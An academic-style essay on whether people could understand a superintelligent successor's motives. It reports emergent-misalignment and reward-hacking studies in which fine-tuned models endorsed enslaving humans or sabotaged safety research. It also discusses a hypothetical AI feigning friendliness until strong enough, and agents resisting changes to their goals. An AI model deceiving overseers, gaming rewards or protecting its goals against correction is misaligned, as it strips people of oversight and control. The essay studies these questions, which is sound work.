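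According to *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), another of Danaher's posts, Agar thinks Bostrom has stretched Lewis's theory too far, because the imagined circumstances in which we are supposed to have these desires make a mockery of the theory. *Why Should We Become Posthuman* (Vaccari 2019) goes further and concludes that Bostrom's argument leaves posthumanity an unintelligible concept. If either objection is right, we have less reason to call these future motives ours, whereas on Bostrom's view they are ours but we may not understand them.

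### A viola player and her friend

An example may show where understanding would fail. Ruth plays the viola in an amateur string quartet with Tom, the cellist, who has known her for thirty years. She enhances herself in stages while Tom remains unenhanced.

Her memory and hearing first improve to the level of the best human musicians. She learns a new part in an evening, and in rehearsal she stops the others over details that Tom hasn't noticed. He can no longer predict when she will stop them, but he knows that she wants the quartet to play well, as he does.

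Next, her hearing goes beyond any human's. She writes a piece with sixty independent parts and can follow them all at once. Tom hears a roar, but she can still show him any three parts and explain how the rest answer them, much as the voices in a fugue do, so he can state her goal fairly well. He also sees roughly why someone might want to write such a piece, as a colour-blind person can see why someone might want to paint, but he can't tell whether she has succeeded.

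Ruth then acquires new senses, and with other enhanced people she invents an art that uses them. When Tom asks what it is, she tells him "music" is the nearest word. He can now say only that she wants to make something a bit like music. He might assume that she wants an audience, or that she cares when a performance begins and ends, and he could be wrong about both. He can barely identify her goal, and he finds it intelligible only through a comparison he can't check.

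After more enhancements, the art no longer gives her anything that music used to give her. "Something like music" would describe only how the art began. Tom may know its whole history, starting with the viola, and still have no idea what she wants.

All this time Ruth has come on Thursdays to play Haydn with the other three. Bostrom's conditions encourage this, since it keeps up an old friendship and uses an old ability. Tom can predict perfectly that she will come. At first she comes because she loves the music and the company. Later she may come as a parent plays snap with a four-year-old, who probably thinks the parent wants to win. Later still, if Vinge is right to worry about fellow-feeling, she may come only because she promised to. She could play the same notes whatever her reason, so Tom might never find out when it changed.

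### Characters learned from human writing

A language model has no history like a person's. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text (pre-training), and later train it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many different characters during pre-training, because predicting a text often means predicting what somebody in it would say. Post-training then brings out and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, someone using an AI assistant is interacting with something roughly like a character in a story. They therefore recommend thinking about an AI's psychology in human terms and adding more admirable AI characters to the text that models learn from.

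This theory helps explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes how the company's model Claude told employees that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. There is no obvious reason to train a program to make that promise, but it is a natural mistake for a system that learned to talk from the writing of people with bodies.

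The Assistant is still a strange character. A forum post, *LLMs roleplay characters*, complains that most companies ask for someone cheerful, truthful and unwilling to embarrass the company, and leave the model to infer what kind of person that would be. The result is apparently someone who uses a customer-service voice all the time, whereas people who use one at work perhaps drop it at home.

If the theory is right, people should be able to identify and understand the Assistant's motives, because it is made from material that people wrote. Those motives might not be good, since people also write about murderers.

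### The model that learned to write bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues produced a character of this worse kind. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills, or chose leading Nazis as dinner guests from history. It gave answers of this sort about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and about 6 per cent of the time on a larger set that they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the eight selected questions.

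Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This model showed almost none of the wider malice. The code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, which seems to have come from what the first set of replies implied about whoever was writing them.

Other researchers soon got similar results. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in a small model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A team at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the misalignment.

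Writing insecure code and having dinner with Nazis both suit a kind of person, familiar from films, who enjoys being wicked, though no practical plan calls for both. Envisioning's glossary entry *Persona selection model* attributes the behaviour to a dark character already present in the model, which fits the harmful examples better than the Assistant does. So even when training went wrong, it produced a recognisable human type.

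It is less clear that this character had motives. The model gave normal answers to most of the questions, and could give both kind and murderous answers to the same one. Someone who really wanted to enslave humanity would probably be more consistent, or at least wouldn't tell strangers. A model can imitate villains because human writing is full of them. That writing contains no real examples of minds far more capable than ours, so a superintelligence could copy only characters that humans invented.

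### Drives that training did not aim at

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that learning from human writing would give a machine human motives. They think training gives a system drives that did well during training, which may have little to do with what its developers intended. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and we ended up with a taste for sweetness. We now make sucralose, which is sweet but gives us practically no energy. Nobody who knew only what natural selection rewarded would have predicted this.

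Our ancestors' taste for sweetness served them well until people could make sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar with AI. A system's drives might fit its training closely while its options are limited, then diverge from it when the system can make new things. In one of their examples, a company trains an AI to delight the people who talk to it, and the AI ends up preferring artificial conversation partners, which are easier to delight. If they are right, a model's apparently human motives are weakest as evidence about the systems we most want to understand, because those systems will have the most options.

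One objection is that natural selection was much cruder than pre-training. Selection could shape our ancestors' brains only through their genes, while pre-training corrects a network word by word against a vast record of what people said. The network should therefore end up closer to its target. But its target is to produce the same words, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an actor can learn to imitate every drunk in a bar without getting drunk.

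A forum version of *The persona selection model* also compares language models to actors or authors. Both sides can therefore agree that the network plays the Assistant as a role. They disagree about whether the network itself wants anything. An author can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, but authors do have motives of their own, such as wanting to finish the book. A network that only predicts may have no equivalent motives, in which case the character's motives are the only ones. If training has also given the network drives of its own, people who understand the character perfectly might still not know what the network will do.

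Yudkowsky has another reason to doubt that a network trained on human writing must think like a human. Somewhere on the internet there may be a list where each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a network predicting the primes from the product would have to factor it, which is far harder when the primes are large. So predicting human writing may take abilities that no human writer had. But having those abilities doesn't require having unfamiliar motives. A network could be superhumanly good at arithmetic while the only character it played was a helpful clerk.

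The comparison with sweeteners also suggests that a strange drive might be easy to identify. Aliens could discover our taste for sweetness by watching us shop. If they knew how our ancestors lived, they could work out where it came from, though they might not see why anyone would enjoy it. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reason to doubt that we could state a successor's goals before building it, or that we would find them worth wanting, but much less reason to think the goals would be hard to understand.

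### Counting the ways training could turn out

Some people expect AI systems to have alien motives because possible alien motives far outnumber human ones. If a huge number of goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and developers intended only a few of them, training seems unlikely to produce an intended one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised arguments of this kind in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). Their main target was the narrower claim that most goals would lead an AI to behave well in training only as a way of gaining power later.

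They replied that if the argument worked, it would also prove that neural networks can't learn. For example, suppose a task consists of twenty yes-or-no questions, and a network learns the right answers to ten. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely correct. If each way were equally likely, the network would have about one chance in a thousand of getting them all right. But networks regularly do well on questions they haven't seen, so they must be much more likely to fit their training in some ways than in others.

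Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that a careful argument would be based on the number of settings of a network's parameters that produce each behaviour, not on the number of behaviours, and that many more settings may produce a simple rule than a patternless list of answers. This seems right, and it means counting could still work in principle. But we would need to know whether more settings produce human-like motives or alien ones, and nobody knows how to count them.

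The 6,000 examples of insecure code were consistent with a model that wrote bad code but otherwise behaved normally, and also with a malicious one. Counting the models that fit the examples doesn't tell us which to expect, but we can look at what training produces. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule of one such narrow training. They looked for runs that learned the task at least as well but left the model better behaved elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They could also partly predict how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be from its internal activity before the narrow training. We would expect this if the malicious character came mostly from what the model had already learned. These results support inheritance, but only for models that start from human writing and then receive a little more training.

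### Learning from scores

Developers now do a lot of further training by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a score for the results. Training a network to predict human writing favours what a human would have written, while reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, even if no human would have thought of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model R1-Zero, which learned to solve problems this way without first studying worked examples, produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read.

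Developers often limit this drift by penalising a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Suppose they maximise the average score minus β times a standard measure of how far the model has moved. Write P(*y*) for the probability that the earlier model gives a reply *y*, and *r*(*y*) for the reply's score. The best possible result of the training then gives each reply a probability proportional to

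P(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

Suppose the earlier model almost always gives an ordinary reply that scores 0, and one time in a million gives a strange reply that scores 1. If β is 1, the new model still gives the strange reply only about three times in a million. If β is 0.05, the odds of the strange reply go up by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the new model gives it about 485 times as often as the ordinary one. The model therefore mostly keeps the behaviour it learned from people if the penalty is strong, but the weaker the penalty, the more the scores determine what it does.

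But a model might learn strange new methods through reinforcement learning and still have a familiar character. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more willing to help people with harmful aims and to sabotage AI safety research. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the effect seemed to depend on what the behaviour implied about the model's character. At least in this case, reinforcement learning changed that character without making it unfamiliar.

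Nobody knows whether this would still be true after far more reinforcement learning. According to Envisioning's glossary, Marks and colleagues leave open whether their account will hold as post-training grows and changes. An AI that works for people needs to talk to them however it learned everything else, so its outward character could easily stay the same even if its motives had changed completely.

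## Whether goals survive growth in intelligence

Knowing a successor's original goals helps us understand its later motives only if it keeps those goals. Bostrom hoped to predict a superintelligence's motives from its design or from the brain it began as, and both methods work only if its goals persist. If machines design ever cleverer machines, as Good described, each one has to pass the goal on to the next.

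The other positions depend less on whether goals survive. Deutsch expects any real thinker to keep revising its aims, and believes we could follow its reasons. Someone who thinks a successor's motives would be opaque to us can grant that it will start out with goals we recognise, because it may outgrow them. But if we could trace each change from the one before, we might still know what the successor wanted at the end.

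### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Suppose the paperclip machine could alter itself to want staples instead. It has to judge this change by its current goal, so it rejects the change because it can foresee that it would then make staples and there would be fewer paperclips. A system can resist gaining a goal as well as having one replaced. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a chess robot that would resist anyone who tried to make it want to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

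Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals from being altered, which he calls goal-content integrity. The argument doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns something relevant. If a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips gives up metallurgy for politics, an observer might wrongly conclude that its final goal has changed.

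Bostrom thinks the reason to preserve one's goals is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive. A program can move to another computer or make exact copies of itself, so it may not care what happens to any one copy. He imagines programs that swap memories and skills so freely that they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society, and suggests that it might be better to distinguish them by their final goals. For such a program, survival might largely mean that something continues to pursue its goal. Even Gallow, who rejects most of Bostrom's list of convergent goals, found that his imaginary agent Sia tends to keep the desires she already has.

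Humans are more casual about preserving their final goals. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they might already want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way, or might want the experience of being a parent, which includes this change in values. He also thinks we often let our final goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are. A machine that knew its goals precisely might let them drift less, but a successor that began as a human would start with our uncertainty.

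### When an agent would change its goals on purpose

Bostrom describes four kinds of situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own final goals. In one, other agents can see what it wants. If nobody will make a deal with an agent that might break its word, the agent may benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting the others check that it has.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper on such cases, *An AGI modifying its utility function in violation of the strong orthogonality thesis*, which he wrote with Yampolskiy and the economist James Miller. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it.) In one story, a machine protects itself from blackmail by changing its utility function so that giving in would be enormously bad by its own standards, and by convincing potential blackmailers that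 it has done so. In another, a machine that wants paperclips needs people to let it become more intelligent. Ideally it would pretend to be friendly until it was strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips. But if people could see through the pretence, it might have to actually become friendly, and then it would no longer want to kill everyone by the time it could.

That story ends well only because the humans can tell what the machine wants. If they couldn't, it would have no reason to change its goals to reassure them, since pretending would work just as well. So this exception helps little with a mind whose goals we can't already identify.

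An agent might also change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who simply care what it wants. Omohundro's examples of goal change mostly involve agents in weak positions. A very poor system might accept payment for a change that made it promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones to avoid destruction. Humans could rarely put a superintelligence in such a position, but another superintelligence might.

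An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, which it can achieve by changing itself. Finally, storing part of a goal may use resources that the agent could better use elsewhere. Suppose a machine has detailed preferences about how to treat humans, then leaves for another galaxy where it expects never to meet one. If it needs the memory for something else, it might delete those preferences. This would be right by its own standards, but it could then mistreat any humans who arrived later.

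Bostrom mentions an odder reason for an agent to change its goals in a note. Some agents might treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. Such an agent might become altruistic towards the others, because this would be evidence that they had become altruistic towards it. But it could get the same result by acting altruistically each time without changing its goals.

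Someone who knew an agent's original goals and its circumstances could foresee many of these changes, because the agent would make them to serve the goals it already had. Changes the agent didn't want would be harder to foresee.

### Wanting to keep a goal and being able to

Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to keep its goals, but the agent may still be unable to keep them. Someone who starts taking a highly addictive drug may want to go on caring about their work and family, but within a year care mostly about the drug. An AI system may be unable to stop its developers from retraining it. If training has left its goals spread across billions of parameters, it may also have no exact record of them, and without one it couldn't easily check whether an improvement had changed them.

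An agent that often improves itself would have to be extremely careful to preserve its goals. If each modification had one chance in a million of spoiling them, the chance that they would survive a million modifications would be (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. For a billion modifications it would be practically zero. Ordinary testing can't easily show that errors are that rare. This is one reason some researchers have asked whether an agent could prove mathematically that its successor would serve its goals.

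The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with what they call the Vingean Principle, that an agent has to be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. If the agent could predict everything the successor would do, it wouldn't need a smarter successor. It has to rely on what it knows about how the successor makes decisions, as Deep Blue's programmers did.

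### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that it is surprisingly hard to prove that an agent's trust in its successor is justified. They looked for agents that "tile", meaning that each would approve a successor with the same important properties, so that those properties would repeat down the generations like tiles across a floor.

Suppose that an agent reasons in a formal theory T, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent performs an action only if it has proved in T that the action is good, in the sense that it serves the agent's goal. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule but can find proofs much faster. The reasoning goes like this:

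1. The successor will perform an action only if T proves that the action is good.
2. The agent can't tell which actions those will be, so it has to prove in T that whatever the successor does will be good.
3. It can easily show that T will have proved each of the successor's actions to be good.
4. To conclude that the actions really are good, it needs a further principle: if T proves that an action is good, then it is good.
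5. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T also proves φ.
6. So if T contained the principle in step 4 for every action, it would prove that every action was good, including the disastrous ones.

A trustworthy theory therefore can't contain the principle, and the agent can't approve the successor in this way.

Löb's theorem is counterintuitive because "if T proves φ, then φ" seems like a harmless thing for T to prove. The proof uses a sentence L which says "if T proves L, then φ". (Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.) Suppose T proved L. Since checking a proof is mechanical, T could also prove that it had proved L, and from these two results it could prove φ. T can go through this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ". The theorem assumes that T also proves "if T proves φ,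 then φ". Together these give "if T proves L, then φ". This is L, so T has proved L, and therefore it proves φ.

The result is odd because the agent already acts on T's proofs, yet it can't prove in T that a faster version of itself would be right to do the same.

The agent might be able to prove the weaker claim that its successor is reliable if the agent itself is. An agent that doubted its own reasoning couldn't do anything. An engineer could give the agent a rule, separate from T, that it may approve any successor that reasons in T. This might work well enough in practice, but the engineer would be building in trust without explaining what justifies it, and the rule wouldn't help with a successor that had found a better way of reasoning than T.

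Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so the obstacle isn't confined to idealised reasoners with endless time to look for proofs. The theorem can also be helpful, because agents that can prove things about each other can use it to cooperate.

### Trusting a weaker theory

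One workaround is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be the weakest theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. No theory in the series includes this assumption about itself, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can prove that a successor reasoning in T₉₉ will act well. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on down to T₀.

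Each generation can then prove less than the one before, at least about which reasoning to trust, even though it was built to be more capable. The chain also ends, because the hundredth successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve a successor of its own. An agent could begin with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead, and that might be enough for any actual machine. But an agent shouldn't have to decide in advance how many times its descendants may improve themselves, and it is strange for their trustworthiness to depend on a number that decreases with each generation.

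Attempts to avoid the countdown have their own problems. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a forum post, the strongest repairs make the agent's reasoning inconsistent, while weaker ones may lead it to put off acting forever. For example, an agent might want somebody to press a certain button at some point. It trusts its successor to make sure this happens, so it doesn't press the button today. If each successor reasons the same way about the next, none of them ever presses the button, although they all want it pressed.

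### What later work achieved

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein proved that certain agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some convenient facts about their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) showed that this is possible in a world described by a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, if the graph has a particular structure. The two then wrote a longer report on trusting smarter successors, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015). Researchers working on this used proof because it was the clearest model available of how to reason about a mind without predicting its actions, and none of them expected real agents to base everything they did on formal proofs.

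Demski and his co-authors replaced proof with probability. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that is very confident in its successor, but has no proof, may avoid the obstacle. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance.

They also had to choose a way of making decisions that wouldn't itself give agents a reason to change. Suppose a being that can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, you would want to be someone who pays, since this is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that would refuse to pay after seeing heads therefore has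 a reason to alter itself before the toss. To avoid this, Demski and his co-authors study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in.

They prove that under certain assumptions such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their best version, the agent needs to know only that its later self will use the same method of choosing, not what that self will do. This is much closer to the position of a mind with a smarter successor than anything in the original work on proofs.

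Demski and colleagues admit that their assumptions are very strong. They assume that each self-modification can change what the agent does in only one situation. The agent also has to know how good its best future action will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Finally, it must be able to coordinate with itself. They imagine an agent that chooses between a green button and a red one, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. Two greens earn it $10, two reds earn it $5, and one of each earns it nothing. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too, and earn $5 instead of $10.

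They also assume that the world is fair, meaning that how well an agent does depends only on how it behaves. This excludes most of Bostrom's social exceptions, in which other agents reward or punish an agent for what it wants.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated paper on a personal website, claims to relax the assumption about knowing the value of future actions. Its agent learns from experience, and the agent's average error shrinks towards zero over time. We have little reason to take an anonymous paper's proofs on trust, but even if they are right, an agent with a small average error can still occasionally make a large one. A single permanent mistake about its goals might turn an agent into something quite different.

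Nobody has shown that goals would fail to survive growth in intelligence, and an agent may have a trustworthy successor without being able to prove it. People trust their future selves without proof. But an agent that wants to preserve its goals (goal-content integrity) may have to choose between improving itself and being sure that it will keep them. It can be sure only if it never becomes much more intelligent. If it improves itself instead, its original goals are weaker evidence about what it will want later.

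### When the world no longer contains what the agent wants

A successor could protect its goals perfectly and still find that they no longer made sense. Suppose we tell a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The machine's first theory of physics treats atoms as basic objects. It then discovers a better theory, in which the basic objects are quantum fields and atoms don't appear. The machine still wants to make diamond, but it no longer knows what in the world counts as diamond.

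This is an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves, and a crisis happens when a new ontology lacks the things the agent's goals were defined over. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the similar example of a machine that must keep a region at a certain temperature, and whose programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms.

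People have been through crises like this, and some of their goals survived while others didn't. People who learned that tables are mostly empty space still wanted solid tables. But someone devoted to punishing witches who came to believe there weren't any would have had nothing left to pursue. De Blanc suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values in such cases, since a machine might use a similar method.

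An agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own sensory inputs, because those stay the same whatever theory it uses to explain them. De Blanc rejects this solution because we want the machine to change the world, and its inputs are only a stand-in for those changes, which it might learn to manipulate. For example, a machine that wanted only to see diamonds could satisfy that goal by looking at photographs of them.

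His own proposal is to translate the goal. He considers simple models with a finite number of states. Each model gives the probability of moving from one state to another when the agent performs an action, and the probability of what the agent will see in each state. A translation φ takes each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with probabilities. A new state's value is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

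U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) × U_old(*r*),

where *s* is a state of the new model and the sum is over the states *r* of the old one.

De Blanc chooses φ so that the two models imitate each other as closely as possible. One uses φ to translate a state in the new model into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back with a second translation, from old to new. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is Σ P × log(P/Q) and equals zero when they are identical. The best pair of translations has the smallest total divergence.

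He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best translation his program found matched the new corridor's ends to the old ends, its second location to the old second, and its fourth to the old third. The middle location corresponded to the old second or the old third, each with a probability of about one half. The agent's new goal was to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

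Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third location from the left. Using the same numbers, this translation makes the middle of the new corridor worth about 0.5 and the fourth location worth 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "second from the right" described the same place, so nobody needed to choose between them. An observer who had written the goal down as "third from the left" would now look for the agent in the wrong place, even though the agent had done its best to keep its goal.

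### Why a goal may have several translations

Sometimes two translations fit both models equally well. Suppose an agent wants a coin to show heads, but the coin is in a sealed box where the agent can neither see it nor turn it over. The agent's new theory describes the coin as being in one of two states, "up" and "down". Matching heads to up and matching heads to down will score equally well, because the coin makes no difference to anything the agent can see or do. De Blanc requires that a translation depend only on the structure of the models and not on their labels, so the agent can't use the word "heads" to choose between them.

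Few people care about coins in sealed boxes, but we do care about some differences that are nearly as hard to detect, such as whether a ring is the one our grandmother wore or a perfect replica. Even when a difference is detectable, an old goal may not specify which side of it matters. The diamond machine may learn that some carbon atoms have eight neutrons instead of the usual six, and that these atoms slowly turn into nitrogen. Its definition of diamond didn't cover neutrons, so the goal could be translated to either include or exclude these atoms. Both translations would agree with the old definition in every case anyone had thought about.

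De Blanc's program found several translations of the corridor. They were local optima, meaning that no small change would improve them, and he reported the best from ten runs. This shows that a simple search can get stuck on a worse translation, but not that the alternatives were equally good. He calls his method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model. A superintelligence might find a better method of comparing models, but even that couldn't choose between translations that were exactly equally good.

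De Blanc also notes that programmers who assign values to states directly have to understand the model those states belong to. They may not understand a model that the agent has learned for itself. A goal that humans wrote as a sentence could therefore end up defined over things no human can represent. An opaque goal seems more likely to arise this way than from a mind that starts out wanting something beyond us. We would still know where the goal came from, and "something like diamond" might describe it well in familiar cases, but that description wouldn't tell us what the agent would want next. Tom had the same problem when Ruth told him, accurately, that "music" was the nearest word for her new art.

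### Agents that can rewrite anything

An agent in an ontological crisis still has a goal to translate. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, imagines an agent for which the idea of having beliefs and desires might be useless. He calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body or structure without losing the ability to make more.

Roden assumes that a creature's mental states depend on its physical state, but that nobody can reduce them to physical states or infer them from physical facts. He considers this assumption modest. A hyperplastic agent about to make a tiny change to itself may be able to predict the physical result exactly. But it can't infer from this what it will believe or want afterwards, or rule out that the change will delete a desire it has now. It would therefore have no use for concepts like belief and desire when planning its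 own future. Roden concludes that we couldn't interpret such an agent in those terms either.

He describes hyperplasticity as an ideal limit that may not be possible in worlds like ours, and he doesn't claim that hyperplastic agents are coming. He intends the example to be "salutary not demonstrative", a warning that our ideas about agency may not apply far beyond creatures like ourselves.

The assumption is stronger than it looks because it combines two claims, that mental states can't be reduced to physical states and that they can't be inferred from them. Many philosophers accept the first claim, and Davidson thought that no strict laws connect mental and physical states. But we can often infer one thing from another without being able to reduce it. Doctors predict that a stroke in a certain part of the brain will affect a patient's speech, and anyone can predict that a few drinks will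 make a shy friend more talkative. If mental states depend on physical states, then two agents in exactly the same physical state and surroundings should want the same things, and a careful agent could record which physical structures go with which desires.

Roden could answer that a record like this covers only the structures the agent has already tried. A hyperplastic agent can always make a change slightly finer than any it has made before, and without laws it can't be sure that a tiny physical difference will make only a tiny mental one. This is a fair reply, but it gives the agent more reason to be cautious than to conclude that it can't predict the effects of a change. A cook who has never used exactly 41 grams of sugar can still make a good guess from what happened with 40 and 42.

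The agent could also copy itself, apply the change to the copy, and watch what the copy does. If Dennett is right that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, this would be a good way to find out what the changed agent wanted, without having to infer it from the copy's structure alone. The copy might behave differently outside the test, or realise that it was being tested. But these difficulties are ordinary when judging someone by what they do, and they don't make talk of desires useless.

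A description of an agent can be useful to observers even if the agent doesn't use it, just as a doctor can learn a lot from blood chemistry that the patient rarely thinks about. A hyperplastic agent might plan its changes to itself entirely in physical terms, while an observer could still predict its behavior well by treating it as wanting electricity. Prediction would be harder if the agent changed itself so often that no pattern lasted long enough to notice. That difficulty would come from how fast its desires changed, and it would remain even if we could infer every mental state from a physical one.

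If Roden's assumption is true after all, an agent that still had final goals would have a strong reason not to use its freedom to rewrite itself. If the paperclip machine couldn't tell whether a change to its structure would delete its desire for paperclips, it would do better to leave its structure alone, or to allow only the kinds of change that had proved safe in the past. It might even remove its ability to make any other kind. The less an agent can predict the effects of rewriting itself, the more reason goal-content integrity gives it not to. So we might expect agents with stable goals to stay well short of hyperplasticity.

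Some agents might fail to preserve their goals as they become more intelligent. An agent whose rivals were improving themselves recklessly might risk its goals to avoid certain defeat. Somebody might build a hyperplastic agent on purpose, or an agent might become one by mistake. Goal-content integrity can restrain only an agent that thinks of itself as having goals to protect. An agent that had already stopped describing itself that way, as Roden imagines, would not have this reason to avoid changing itself.

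## Whether a smarter agent's goals can be inferred from what it does

An observer who can't be sure that a successor has kept its original goals could try to infer its present ones from its behavior. If a man at a bus stop keeps looking at his watch and then up the road, we conclude that he wants the bus to come. Machine learning researchers have tried to specify exactly what this kind of inference requires. It depends heavily on what we already assume about the man.

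### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a score, or reward, and produces behaviour that earns more of it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the reverse problem, in which an observer sees the behaviour, assumes that it is the best way to earn some reward, and tries to work out what the reward is for. They suggested using this to teach a machine from an expert's example, or to discover what an animal or other natural system is trying to achieve.

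The mathematical setting has a list of states the world could be in and a list of actions. A policy says what the agent does in each state. A reward function gives a number R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) to each step in which the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and ends up in state *s*′. The agent aims for the largest possible total reward, but later rewards count for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later.

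A reward function fits an agent's behaviour if no other policy would earn more under it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Oh, derives that when rewards depend only on the current state, each of the agent's actions must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that gives zero to everything, because every policy then earns the same. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, explains that Ng and Russell therefore added requirements to choose among the functions that fit. For example, an observer can prefer the reward under which the agent's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is practical, but it may not select the agent's real reward.

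Some of the ambiguity remains even if the observer has unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue what different kinds of evidence leave undetermined. The best-known case is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues had analysed in 1999. Give each state any number you like, Φ(*s*), and change the reward to

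R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The best policy under the old reward is still the best under the new one, in every environment. Suppose a delivery robot can pass through a workshop on its way to a customer. Let Φ be 5 for the workshop and 0 everywhere else, and let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the robot enters the workshop on its first step, it gains an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it leaves on its second step, it loses 5, which is discounted to 4.5 because it comes a step later. If it stays forever, it loses 0.5 at every step, and these losses also add up to 4.5 after discounting. The gain and the losses cancel in both cases, so the robot behaves exactly as it would if it didn't care about the workshop.

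Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits would lead to the same result in practice. Shaping is harmless to anyone who only wants to predict the robot. The two rewards do differ in whether the robot gets anything for arriving at the workshop, but it is hard to see why someone who wants to know its final goals should count this as a difference in motives if it could never affect a choice.

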